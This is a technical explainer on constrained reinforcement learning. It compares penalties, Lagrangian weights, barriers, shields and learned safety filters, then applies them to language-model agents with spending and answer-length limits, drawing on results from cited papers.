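Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey object in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that P3O gives the agent no reason to stay well below the limit. Their version, IP3O, replaces the kink with a smooth curve that also gives the agent a small reward for staying below the limit. They state that this has the same solution as the original problem if the multiple is at least as large as the correct Lagrange multiplier. That can't be true in general, because the curve still slopes at the limit. With a multiple of 2 and their curve parameter α at 0.5, the robot's best average cost is about 0.65, not 1. The gap acts as a safety margin. In their experiments,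 a smaller α gave higher rewards and more frequent violations.

Barrier methods penalise the agent increasingly steeply as it approaches the limit. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a logarithmic barrier that continues as a straight line near the limit and beyond it. If m is the distance below the limit, the barrier has the same effect as a weight of 1/(τm), up to a maximum of τ. With τ = 10, the weight is 0.1 at a distance of 1 and 1 at a distance of 0.1, so the robot settles at an average cost of 0.9. The weight depends only on the current cost, not on a sum accumulated earlier in training.

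The paper compares its method, PCPO, with others on four simulated robots with speed limits, using six seeds. The table gives average costs with 95% confidence intervals.

| Robot | Limit | TRPO-Lagrangian | APPO (augmented) | IPO (barrier) | PCPO (barrier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 259 ± 40 | 249 ± 4 | 247 ± 10 | 239 ± 3 |
| Walker | 333 | 295 ± 61 | 336 ± 8 | 344 ± 8 | 313 ± 18 |
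| Ant | 465 | 467 ± 110 | 460 ± 4 | 505 ± 25 | 449 ± 8 |
| HalfCheetah | 450 | 515 ± 294 | 449 ± 4 | 476 ± 29 | 432 ± 16 |

The plain Lagrangian method comes near the limit on some robots, but with very large uncertainty. The augmented version is within 5 of the limit in every case, which is what a designer wants when the budget applies to an average. PCPO stays below all four limits and earns the highest return on two of the robots.

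An ordinary logarithmic barrier is undefined outside the limit, where untrained agents usually start. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) set each limit according to the current policy's performance and let the barrier push the policy towards the real limit. They trained several legged robots with more than ten constraints and only three reward terms. They chose a barrier partly because Lagrangian methods are sensitive to settings such as the initial weight.

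### When the limit is zero

With d = 0, the update becomes λ ← λ + ηC. Costs can't be negative, so the weight never falls. This is harmless if some finite weight is enough to make the agent comply. The robot with two routes stops cutting through by the time the weight reaches 2, so its cost drops to zero and the weight stops rising.

Suppose instead that the robot has a 1% chance of skidding into the area on every useful route. At η = 0.05, the weight rises by at least 0.0005 per update for as long as the robot keeps working. Once the weight reaches 6,000, the expected penalty of 0.01 × 6,000 cancels the return of 60, and the robot's best option is to stand still. If standing still also carries some risk, the weight never stops rising.

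The weight can also grow without bound when a compliant policy exists. Suppose the robot can gain x reward by driving closer to the tape, at an average cost of x². At weight λ its best choice is x = 1/(2λ), which has a cost of 1/(4λ²). That cost is 0.01 at λ = 5 and 0.0001 at λ = 50, but it never reaches zero, so the weight never converges. After a million updates the weight would be about 33 and still rising, with one violation in roughly 4,500 episodes, which may be good enough in practice.

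Theory usually rules this out by assuming a strictly feasible policy, whose average cost c₀ is below the limit. If that policy returns R₀ and the best policy within the limit returns R*, the correct weight is at most

(R* − R₀)/(d − c₀)

since a larger weight would give the strictly feasible policy a Lagrangian above R*, which isn't possible at the correct weight. With R₀ = 60, c₀ = 0 and returns of at most 100, this ceiling is 40 for a limit of 1 and 4,000 for a limit of 0.01. For a limit of zero, no policy can be strictly feasible and the ceiling disappears.

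Designers can cap the weight, as Tessler and colleagues allow, but once it reaches the cap it acts as a fixed penalty. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that the sum in a PID update grows quickly when the limit is tight and the initial policy is unsafe, and replaces it with a weighted average of recent excesses. This limits the weight's growth, but the weight fades once the violations stop. So if a task needs a weight of 4, and K_P and K_I add up to 8, the average cost settles 0.5 above the limit.

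### Training against a stricter limit

As a simple precaution, the designer can train with a lower limit than the real one. The margin can absorb estimation errors, and it can also limit how often single episodes have too many violations, even though the constraint applies only to the average. By Markov's inequality, the chance of five or more violating steps in an episode is at most the average number of violating steps per episode divided by five. To keep that chance at or below 5%, the designer can train with an average limit of 0.25.

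Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, analyze margins that shrink during training. Their algorithm lowers the cost limit in episode k by a margin roughly proportional to 1/√k. Over K episodes, the errors in the estimated costs and the margins both add up to something proportional to √K, and the margins cancel the errors. With high probability, the total excess over the original limit therefore stays below a constant, however long training lasts. The reward lost during learning still grows roughly as √K.

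The result assumes that the designer knows the cost of a strictly feasible policy, which requires a limit above zero. It applies only to problems with finite numbers of states and actions. "Excess" means the sum of C − d over all episodes, so the robot that alternates between its two routes would pass. The margins in the proof are far too large to use. For 100 states, four actions, 100 steps and a limit of 1, the margin falls below 0.5 only after more than 10¹⁶ episodes. A designer can still use a shrinking margin but has to find its size by experiment.

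### How well learned weights work

Tessler and colleagues tested their method on six simulated robots that had to keep average motor torque below 25%. They compared it with four fixed weights, of which 0.1 was the most competitive.

| Robot | Torque, λ = 0.1 | Torque, learned λ | Reward, λ = 0.1 | Reward, learned λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 32.8% | 24% | 16.5 | 72.7 |
| Walker | 13.6% | 25.2% | 823.5 | 591.6 |
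| Hopper | 15.7% | 26% | 865.9 | 1,138.5 |
| Humanoid | 28.5% | 24.3% | 1,151.8 | 606.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 13.9% | 26.7% | −0.4 | 1,547.1 |
| Ant | 16.6% | 15.2% | 1,012.2 | 1,031.5 |

The same fixed weight was too low for two robots and stricter than necessary for the others, while the learned weight brought five of the six within two percentage points of the limit, though three of those were slightly over it. The walker already complied with no penalty, using 24.6% torque and earning 3,364, and the learned weight made it much worse at its task. The fixed weights also jumped from 0.00001 to 0.1, and a finer search might have found better ones. The experiment supports learned weights mainly as a way to avoid that search.

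In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) went further and removed the task reward altogether. Their robot has six telescopic legs with wheels and had to stand up from a random pose. Constraints described the whole task: the robot had to reach the target pose and be level at the final step, and it could not fall, touch the floor with its body, or swing a leg too fast. The learned weights determined how much each constraint mattered. Five hand-designed reward functions failed to produce the target pose.

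PPO-Lagrangian and graded termination both failed to learn this task. SAC-Lagrangian and the paper's own QRSAC-Lagrangian learned it, with QRSAC-Lagrangian converging faster. PPO-Lagrangian and graded termination probably failed because the constraint on the final pose gives no signal until the last step. Both also failed in a simpler pendulum test when the constraint applied only at the last step.

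Graded termination, like any form of termination, is weak on the last step. With a reward of 1 per step, a robot that stands up wrongly on that step loses at most 1. A large reward for the final pose could fix this, but the designer would then have to choose its size, which is the work that Ishihara and colleagues wanted to avoid.

PPO-Lagrangian's failure needs a different explanation, since it learns weights just as SAC-Lagrangian does. SAC reuses old experience, while PPO discards it after each update. According to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), SAC-Lagrangian usually needs less data but has biased value estimates, while PPO-Lagrangian is usually more stable but needs more data. Ishihara and colleagues trained with a single simulated robot, which puts PPO and graded termination at a disadvantage because both are usually run on many robots in parallel.

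Changing the weight also changes what a value estimate has to predict if it combines reward and cost. *SGPC* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which separate networks predict future reward and future cost, so neither has to relearn when the weight changes.

The learned weights also show the problem with zero limits. The weight for falling settled early because the robot soon stopped falling. The weights for body contact and leg swing kept rising, and under the final policy the robot's body still touched the floor 0.6% of the time. Ishihara and colleagues also ended the episode when the robot fell or swung a leg too fast, so their method combined Lagrangian weights with early termination. The trained policy stood the real robot up from all 19 poses they tried.

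### Which limits suit which method

A Lagrangian method is the better choice when the agent may use more of its budget in some episodes than in others, as with a limit on a fleet's average energy use. A stop that enforces the same limit in every episode gives up the extra reward from uneven use, as the earlier example of the robot with two routes showed. With an average limit, the agent also doesn't need to see its running total, which keeps the learning problem smaller.

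When a budget applies to each episode, the running total matters, so a stop based on accumulated penalties is the safer choice. It is also safer for a per-step limit of zero, where a Lagrangian weight can only rise. A single weight can't express a positive per-step limit unless the designer redefines cost as the amount above that limit, which again makes the limit zero.

Lagrangian methods require less knowledge of the reward. The designer sets the limit in the constrained quantity's own units, such as steps or kilowatt-hours, and doesn't have to work out how much the agent could gain from a violation. But the designer still has to tune the step size, the initial weight and any PID settings, and a bad choice may show up only as oscillation late in training. A stop needs a floor and a charge, which the designer can calculate from the range of rewards if violations are certain, but not if they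 happen by chance.

Stopping an episode early also requires knowing the cost while the episode is running, whereas a Lagrangian method can use costs that arrive later. If the warehouse's staff learn about damaged parcels only from complaints a week afterwards, they can't stop the episode in time, but they can still raise the weight on the cost before the next round of training.

The two methods can also be combined by ending each episode at the first violation and using a Lagrangian update to set the one-time penalty. The update raises the penalty when more than 0.1% of episodes end in a violation and lowers it when fewer do. Ending the episode limits the damage from a violation, while adjusting the penalty controls how often violations happen. Since a target of 0.1% means one violation in 1,000 episodes, each adjustment should be based on several thousand episodes. With fewer, the penalty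 will mostly change in response to random variation.

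## Comparing with shielding

Penalties, reward floors and Lagrangian weights take effect after the agent has violated a constraint. A shield checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces any unsafe ones. The designer therefore has to know, or let the system learn, what each action can lead to.

### How a shield works

Suppose the warehouse robot is driving down a narrow aisle towards the marked area. It moves 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step and can change its speed by at most 1 per step. These rules are a model of the robot because they determine its next position and speed for every action.

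The model shows the states from which the robot can still stay out of the area. If it brakes from speed 3, it moves 2 more cells, then 1, then stops, so it needs at least 3 free cells ahead. At speed 2 it needs 1, and at speed 1 it needs none. A robot at speed 3 with one free cell is still outside the area but can no longer avoid a violation, because even if it brakes, it moves 2 cells and ends up inside.

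The shield then checks where each action would take the robot. In this example, the robot is at speed 2 with 4 free cells ahead.

| Action | New speed | Free cells left | Free cells needed to stop | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 3 | 1 | 3 | Blocks |
| Keep speed | 2 | 2 | 1 | Allows |
| Brake | 1 | 3 | 0 | Allows |

Accelerating doesn't take the robot into the area on this step, so a check that looked only one step ahead would allow it. If the robot chooses to accelerate, the shield makes it keep its speed or brake instead.

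In larger problems, a program finds the safe states by elimination. It starts with every state outside the area. In each round, it removes the states in which every action could lead into the area or to a state removed in an earlier round, and it stops when a round removes nothing. In the aisle, the first round removes speed 3 with one free cell. The second round removes speed 3 with two free cells, because braking leaves the robot at speed 2 with no free cells, which the first round also removed.

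In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues treat this as a game in which the environment always picks the worst outcome the model allows. Their example is a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge. The model must be conservative, meaning it covers everything the real system might do, but it can leave out whatever doesn't affect safety. The model for the robot's shield must include the robot's position and speed, but not the contents of its parcels. If the model is conservative and the robot starts in a safe state, the robot never enters the area, in training or in use, whichever learning algorithm it runs.

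With a per-step reward floor, the robot could accelerate with 4 free cells left, and the episode would end one step later, when the robot was already inside. A correct shield would have prevented this violation. But the floor only has to detect a violation, so the designer doesn't need to know anything about the brakes.

### When outcomes depend on chance

If the wheels can slip, a rule that forbids all risk may leave the robot with no allowed action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines the risk of an action as the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows actions whose risk is at or below a threshold. If no action qualifies, it allows only the least risky ones.

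The threshold applies to each action, but the risks add up over an episode. Their sample code uses a threshold of 0.05 and looks 15 steps ahead. A shield with that threshold would let the robot cut a corner with a 1% chance of slipping into the area. If the robot did this on each of 100 steps, it would have a 63% chance of at least one violation. The shield would allow this because it calculates the risk of each action as if the robot will behave safely afterwards. To keep the chance of a violation over the whole episode to at most 1%, the designer would need a threshold of 0.0001 and a calculation that looks ahead to the end of the episode.

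A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. If it acts before, it gives the agent a list of allowed actions, which requires a learning algorithm that can handle such a list. If it acts after, it replaces an unsafe choice with the safest action available, the safe action the agent values most, or a fixed action such as braking.

Pranger and Könighofer's software, TempestPy, calculates the risks and connects the shield to Gymnasium environments. The designer still has to write the model and a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's states. For a worst-case guarantee, the designer can replace random events in the model with an opponent that always picks the most harmful event.

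### Shields and penalties in Atari games

*Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) tested both approaches on Atari games. One rule forbade moving in the same direction four times in a row. Another, in Breakout, required the paddle to stay within a certain horizontal distance of the ball. If a move would break the rule, the shield replaced it with the agent's next-best move. The shield needed no model of the game because a move that obeyed the rule was always available.

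The table gives violations per 100 steps. The penalty column uses the weight with the fewest violations among those they tried.

| Game and rule | No constraint | Penalty | Shield in training and use | Shield in training only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, repeated moves | 10.88 | 5.39 | 0 | 14.62 |
| Seaquest, repeated moves | 9.74 | 2.71 | 0 | 8.30 |
| Breakout, repeated moves | 13.59 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.09 |
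| Breakout, paddle near ball | 13.40 | 6.15 | 0 | 0.11 |

The shield prevented every violation while it was running. After Quint and colleagues removed it, the Breakout agents mostly kept to the rules, but the Space Invaders agent broke its rule more often than an agent trained without constraints. A shield alone gives the agent no reason to avoid forbidden moves, because it replaces them without penalty.

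Complying with the paddle rule also lowered the average score, from 272 with no constraint to 218 with the shield. With the penalty, the average was 315, but the agent still broke the rule on about 6% of steps.

### Moving an action to the nearest safe one

When actions are continuous, such as a motor's thrust, a shield can replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one, which is called action projection. This requires a model of the system, limits on the size of disturbances, and usually a convex set of safe actions, so that only one safe action is closest. If the disturbances stay within their limits and the agent starts in a safe state, the constraint always holds.

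Projection can make different actions look the same to the agent. Suppose the robot can safely increase its speed by at most 0.5 metres per second. Whether it chooses 0.8 or 2, the shield changes the increase to 0.5, so the reward and next state are the same. The agent can't learn that 0.8 was closer to safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) calls this action aliasing and studies how it affects two designs.

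In the first design, the projection is part of the environment. The environment corrects the agent's action, and the agent has to learn the effect of the correction from experience. In the second design, the projection is the last layer of the policy, and training calculates how a change in the agent's choice would change the corrected action. If the robot chooses 0.8, a slightly different choice would still be corrected to 0.5, so the calculated effect is zero and the agent has nothing to learn from.

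Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both designs. For algorithms such as A2C, which estimate the values of states instead of actions, the training updates are also identical. The designs differ with TD3, whose policy picks one definite action in each state. The table shows TD3 results for stabilising a simulated quadrotor, averaged over seven training runs with ten tests each. The penalty is proportional to the squared distance between the chosen and corrected actions, and its weight here is the largest they tried.

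| Projection | Penalty for corrections | Corrections per episode | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the environment | None | 194 | −49.4 |
| In the environment | Weight 2 | 46 | −42.8 |
| In the policy | None | 200 | −66.3 |
| In the policy | Weight 2, with a separate value estimate | 135 | −44.3 |

Without a penalty, both agents relied on corrections almost constantly. The penalty helped because it measures how far the agent's choice was from a safe action. The two penalised versions had similar returns, but projecting in the policy took 3 to 12 times as much computing time across the tasks.

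The penalty didn't help in every task. In a navigation task where the shortest route ran close to obstacles, a penalty weight of 2 in the environment version lowered the return from −34 to −48, and corrections rose from 84 to 97 per episode. On a pendulum that already needed almost no corrections, the same weight lowered the return from −12 to −45. It therefore makes sense to start with the environment version and no penalty, and to add one only if the agent depends heavily on corrections.

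The designer also has to decide which action the agent learns from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends that value estimates use the action that was carried out. If the robot chooses to accelerate and the shield makes it brake, crediting the result to accelerating would make accelerating look safe. The environment version does credit the chosen action, and it still beat the policy version on three of the four tasks when neither had a penalty. This is fine as long as the shield stays on, because choosing to accelerate then leads to braking, but it becomes dangerous if someone removes the shield.

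### Filters that learn what is unsafe

A designer without a model can train a second set of value estimates to predict safety. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) divides states into safe, unsafe and irrecoverable. The robot at speed 3 with one free cell is in an irrecoverable state.

Their safety estimates come from a separate reward of up to 1 for each step outside the unsafe region. Entering the region on step t brings a penalty of 1/(γᵗ(1 − γ)). At γ = 0.99, the penalty grows from 100 at the start of an episode to 273 after 100 steps, which cancels the effect of discounting. In a system without randomness, the correct value is therefore positive for every safe state and negative for every irrecoverable one. The filter keeps the task policy's action if that action's safety value is above zero, and otherwise takes the action with the highest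 safety value.

This guarantee requires exact values, and learned values are only approximate. A designer can compensate by raising the threshold above zero, which makes the filter intervene earlier. In a simulated car task, Sue and colleagues used a threshold of 67.38, which they found by searching over settings. The filtered policy had no violations in tests of 100 episodes, and it had the highest return of the methods without violations. That result is still consistent with a true violation rate of up to 3%. The filter also can't learn to predict violations unless some occur during training.

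Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020) use a simpler rule for problems with a finite number of states in *Assured RL*. Whenever an action causes damage, the algorithm permanently forbids that action in that state. It also forbids actions that lead to a state with no permitted actions left. If the agent reaches such a state, the algorithm ends the episode before any damage happens. In a maze where hitting a wall counted as damage, they trained 1,000 agents with this rule and 1,000 with ordinary Q-learning. Violations levelled off under the rule, while the ordinary agents kept hitting walls because some of their actions were random.

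Each violation removes one action from one state, so the total can't exceed the number of state–action pairs. A robot with 500 states and 3 actions could commit at most 1,500 violations in all of its training. A reward floor limits violations only within each episode. But the algorithm will eventually forbid any action that carries even a small risk, if the robot keeps trying it. If cutting a corner causes a slip 1% of the time, there is a 99% chance that the algorithm will forbid it within 500 attempts. If every route carries a small risk, the robot would eventually have no permitted routes.

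### Judging a state by its worst future moment

Reachability methods also estimate whether the agent can stay safe, but they use the worst cost at any future moment instead of a sum of costs. A reachability value of 0 means no violation will happen. For the robot at speed 3 with one free cell, the current cost is 0 but the reachability value is 1.

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the classic version is hard to use. It requires known dynamics and assumes that an action taken in a given state always has the same result. It also calculates values on a grid that grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, four variables need 100 million grid points and six need a trillion.

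The method needs no model and handles randomness by learning the probability of a future violation. This probability is 1 in a state that violates the constraint, and in any other state it is the average of the probabilities in the possible next states.

The worst cost is the same whether the robot spends one step inside the area or twenty, so minimising it gives a robot already inside no reason to leave quickly. Ganai and colleagues therefore minimise the discounted total cost when a violation is unavoidable. They prove that training converges to a locally optimal policy for this combined objective, but this doesn't guarantee safety during training.

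*Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* (Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) covers tasks where the agent has to reach a goal and stay safe afterwards. Earlier reachability methods checked for violations only until the agent reached the goal. A robot that arrived at a loading bay at speed 3, with one free cell between the bay and the tape, would count as a success even if it then crossed the tape. The new value is the smaller of the agent's best goal score and its worst safety margin over the whole run, so it is positive only if the agent reaches the goal and stays safe throughout.

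Sharpless and colleagues compared their algorithm with ten others, using 1,000 test runs in each environment. The tasks included flying a simulated F-16 through a target zone without hitting a wall beyond it. Their algorithm ranked first or second on every task. They also added noise to a simulated running robot that had to reach a goal and avoid obstacles. At moderate noise, their algorithm's peak success rate beat the next best by 8% to 22%, based on the best of three training runs. At high noise, all the algorithms did equally badly.

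The theory doesn't yet give a guarantee when results are random. Suppose a robot will enter the area on exactly one of two steps, each equally likely. The average cost is 0.5 on each step, so the worst average is 0.5, but every run contains a violation with a cost of 1. This algorithm also shapes only what the agent learns. To check each action during use, the designer would have to build a filter from the learned values.

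### Objections to shields

The most serious objection is that the shield's model may be wrong. If the robot's brakes take effect one step late on a wet floor, it needs 3 free cells instead of 1 to stop from speed 2. The shield in the aisle example allows that speed with 2 free cells left, so the robot would slide into the area. A conservative model would assume late brakes everywhere, but then the shield would allow only braking in that example, even on a dry floor.

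Another reply is to improve the model with data. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) starts with a shield and uses one set of data to propose a larger safe region. It accepts the new shield only if the proposal passes a test on separate data. This protects against a shield that fits only the data that produced it, but not against conditions missing from both sets.

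Shields can also block the experience needed to correct their models. If the model wrongly treats an aisle as slippery, the robot never drives down it, so it never learns that the aisle is safe. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its shield during training and has to try actions that the current shield blocks, which trades some safety for information. The designer can avoid this trade by doing the risky exploration in a simulator or a closed-off part of the warehouse. The problem doesn't arise with an accurate model and no randomness, because the shield then blocks only actions that make a violation unavoidable.

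Finally, agents can come to depend on the shield, as the Space Invaders and quadrotor results show. This matters little if the shield is always on. If it might fail, the designer should test the agent without it in a simulator, log how often the shield intervenes, and consider giving the agent a small penalty when it does.

### Combining a shield with a floor

A designer with many constraints doesn't have to model all of them. Suppose people work behind one line of tape in the warehouse and wet paint lies behind another. The designer could protect the people with a shield, which needs only a model of the robot's position, speed and brakes, and protect the paint with a floor on the running sum of penalties.

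The two limits can conflict. If the robot can avoid the people only by driving through the paint, the shield should send it through the paint, but the penalties for those steps should still count towards the floor. Otherwise the robot could drive towards the people on purpose to make the shield send it on a shortcut through the paint, and the penalties wouldn't count.

The sum that the environment compares with the floor should exclude any penalty for interventions, because a blocked action isn't a violation. The episode should still end if the robot enters the area where people work. A correct shield prevents this, so a single entry shows that the model or the shield is wrong. The designer should find the fault before the robot runs again.

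The table compares the four methods. The entries for the shield assume one that the designer computes from a model.

| Method | Guarantee | Knowledge needed | Violations in training | Protection in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | The best policy complies if the penalty is large enough, but training may not find it | The largest gain from violating, and how likely a violation is | No limit | Only what the agent has learned |
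| Reward floor | A maximum total cost per episode, if the agent really stops | The cost or penalised reward on each step, and the range of task rewards | Up to the maximum in every episode | Limits further violations if the stop stays in place |
| Lagrangian method | Average cost within the limit after training converges, under certain conditions | The limit on average cost, and costs that may arrive late | No limit, and often many early on | Only what the agent has learned |
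| Shield | No violations, or a limited risk per action, if the model is right and the agent starts in a safe state | What each action can lead to | None, or few if the shield allows some risk | Blocks unsafe actions for as long as it runs |

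## Worked case: a language-model agent with a spending limit

Suppose a company trains a language model to answer research questions, with a budget of $1 for each question. On each turn, the agent writes some text, which may include a request to use a tool, and the environment returns the result. A web search costs 5 cents and a database query costs 30 cents. The episode ends when the agent submits an answer, and the task reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The cost of a turn is the money the agent spends on it, and the $1 limit applies to the total cost of every episode.

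*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) studies tasks like this, where each tool call has a price and total spending has a hard limit. A budget can also limit the number of turns, tool calls or tokens (the word fragments a language model produces).

### A halt with no overshoot

With a penalty of −1 for each cent spent, the $1.00 budget becomes a floor of −100 on the running sum of penalties. If the environment checks the floor only after each purchase, an agent that has spent 95 cents can buy a 30-cent database query and finish at $1.25. The earlier remedy, which leaves room for one more step at the highest cost, would prevent this by ending the episode once spending passed 70 cents, but it could leave almost 30 cents of the budget unused.

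Neither problem arises if the environment knows the price before the purchase. It can halt the episode whenever

money spent so far + price of the next action > budget

Every action the check allows therefore keeps total spending within the budget. An agent that has spent 95 cents can still buy a search but not a query. The check works like a shield that uses a price list as its only model.

A limit on turns is easy to check in advance because each turn adds exactly one to the count. To enforce a token limit, the software can stop generating text when it reaches the limit. If the agent writes code that calls tools in a loop, nobody may know the number of calls beforehand, so the environment has to count them as the code runs and halt it before the first call that would exceed the limit. Some prices are known only afterwards, such as the price of a computing job billed by the minute. The designer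 can cap such a job's running time and reserve enough money for the longest possible run.

The halt also needs a stop value. If an unfinished task earns 0, the halt deters an agent that could have finished within the budget and earned 1. But an agent that can't finish earns 0 either way, so it has no reason to stop early and report what it has found. A penalty of K for being halted would give it a reason. If its chance of finishing in time is q, the expected reward for carrying on is q − K(1 − q), which is positive only when q is above K/(1 + K). The agent gives up when its chance falls below 9% at K = 0.1 and below 50% at K = 1, so a large penalty would make it abandon many tasks it could have finished.

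The training code should record the halt as a termination, as *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) does for agents that run out of turns.

### Ten reward designs

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) compares ten ways of building a budget into the reward, along with training on the task reward alone. The agents are Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. In AppWorld, the agent does everyday digital tasks by writing code that calls simulated apps, with a budget of turns, tool calls or tokens. In BabyAI, it moves through a grid described in text, with a budget of turns.

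Each policy handled one type of resource but six different budgets, which for the larger model in AppWorld, for example, ranged from 10 to 29 turns. The agent saw its total budget at the start and its remaining budget after every turn.

In the table, R is the task reward (0 or 1), c is the amount spent divided by the budget, x is the overspend as a share of the budget (0 if there is none), and v is 1 if the agent overspends and 0 otherwise. σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Λ is learned and acts as a separate Lagrangian weight for each budget, with a target of at most 5% of attempts overspending.

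The third column, calculated from the formulas, shows when an agent that has used its whole budget without finishing gets a higher expected return by carrying on than by stopping and failing. It gives the chance of success above which carrying on to 1.5 times the budget has the higher expected return. The last column is the average gap, in percentage points, between a design's success rate within budget and that of the best design at the same budget.

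| Design | Return | Chance that makes overspending worthwhile | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trunc | R, with a halt before any overspend | Can't overspend | 7.56 |
| Gate | R(1 − v) | None, but no loss either | 3.33 |
| Gate-Neg | R(1 − v) − v | None | 6.00 |
| Linear-Cost | R − min(c/2, 1) | 25% | 3.75 |
| Sigmoid | R − σ(2(c − 1)) | 23% | 4.31 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | R + 1 − 2σ(2x) | 46% | 3.82 |
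| Linear-Mag | R − min(x, 1)/2 | 25% | 14.01 |
| Exp-Mag | R · e^(−2x) | Any | 4.32 |
| Rate | R − Λv, with Λ at most 1 | Λ | 7.46 |
| Dual | R − Λv − min(x, 1)/2, with Λ at most 0.5 | 25% to 75%, depending on Λ | 2.92 |

Eight of the designs give the unmodified task reward when spending is at or below the limit. Linear-Cost and Sigmoid penalize spending even within the budget, so a success that uses exactly the whole budget receives a reward of 0.5, and one that uses half of it receives about 0.75.

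Of the designs that allow overspending, only Gate-Neg makes overspending strictly worse than failing within the budget. The others are soft constraints to varying degrees. But the break-even chance doesn't predict how well a design works. Linear-Cost and Linear-Mag both have a break-even chance of 25%, yet the gap is 3.75 for Linear-Cost and 14.01 for Linear-Mag. One difference is that Linear-Cost always gives more reward for finishing sooner.

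### What the agents learned

Stating the budget in the prompt wasn't enough. With 36 turns in AppWorld, the untrained models solved only 37% (9B) and 19% (4B) of tasks within budget. Training on task reward alone helped, but the better budget-based rewards helped more, including at budgets not used in training. The improvement also carried over to ASTRA, a separate set of personal-assistant tasks, without retraining.

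Part of the improvement came from making more tool calls per turn. With a budget of 10 turns, agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual made around 1.9 calls per turn, compared with about 1 for agents trained on task reward alone. With a budget of 32 turns, the budget-trained agents made 1.5 to 1.6. The prompt advised all the agents to combine calls, but only the budget-based rewards encouraged it.

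Trunc did worse than Gate, even though it enforces the limit exactly and both give zero for failing to finish within the budget. Lamb and colleagues attribute the difference to what the agent learns from. They sample eight attempts at the same task and budget, and compare each return with the group's average. Under Gate, an attempt that overspends continues to its end, and if another attempt in the group succeeded, training discourages the actions taken past the limit. Trunc stops the attempt at the limit, so training has no such actions to discourage.

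Comparing attempts within a group is also why Dual has a size-based penalty as well as a learned price. If all eight attempts overspend and fail, Rate gives each one −Λ, so every reward equals the average and the agent learns nothing. Dual still ranks a small overspend above a large one, unless all eight attempts spend at least twice the budget.

Most of these comparisons use a single training run per design. When Lamb and colleagues repeated Linear-Mag with two more seeds, the three runs differed by about ten percentage points at intermediate budgets. The six best designs are within 1.4 points of each other on average, so their order could easily change. Sigmoid-Gate had the highest success rate at individual budgets more often than any other design, but only 20% of the time.

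When nothing enforced the budget, Gate-Neg generally stayed within it most often, though its success rate was somewhat lower. No design complied perfectly, and Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget still requires a cutoff during deployment. A sensible approach would be to train the agent with Gate or Dual, so that it learns the consequences of overspending, and to add the cutoff at deployment.

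Halting an agent just before it reports its findings can waste its work. Anthropic's *Task budgets* documentation describes a token budget for a whole series of actions, which is meant to let the model summarise its findings and finish gracefully as it approaches the limit. The code example sets a separate maximum number of tokens.

Spending limits remain largely untested, and Lamb and colleagues leave them to future work, along with other costs that vary by chance. A fixed price list would make spending as easy to count as tool calls, but their results don't cover tasks where one call costs six times as much as another.

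### Limits on the length of an answer

Training a model to reason within a maximum length is a simpler version of the same problem. Each answer is one episode, each token counts as 1 toward the limit, and the software can cut the answer off exactly at the limit. Researchers disagree about whether to add a penalty that starts before the limit.

*DAPO* (2025), which describes a system for training models on mathematics, sets a hard limit on answer length by cutting answers off at 20,480 tokens. Within that limit, it sets a soft one with a length penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows linearly to 1 at the cutoff. Before the penalty, a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one −1, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5.

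The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, as the researchers added one technique after another.

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard group-based training (GRPO) | 30% |
| + ignore answers that reach the cutoff | 36% |
| + allow larger increases for unlikely tokens | 38% |
| + length penalty before the cutoff | 41% |
| + give every token equal weight | 42% |
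| + skip questions with all answers right or all wrong | 50% |

Ignoring the cut-off answers raised accuracy by 6 points, probably because the model no longer lost reward for reasoning that was sound but long. But it also removes the deterrent against reaching the cutoff, since doing so has no effect on training. The length penalty added 3 points, though its effect could be different without the earlier changes. The table shows accuracy but not how often answers reached the limit.

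Later results for both techniques are mixed. *VL Norm* (2025) tested both on a number puzzle with a 3-billion-parameter model, and neither helped. Ignoring cut-off answers led to the longest answers, while the early penalty led to the shortest and seemed to limit exploration. *Part I* (2025), which compares training techniques for reasoning models, found that ignoring cut-off answers helped with a limit of 8,000 tokens but made answers longer at 20,000. In a run of 16,000 GPU-hours in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), replacing forced interruptions of the model's reasoning with a length penalty didn't improve performance.

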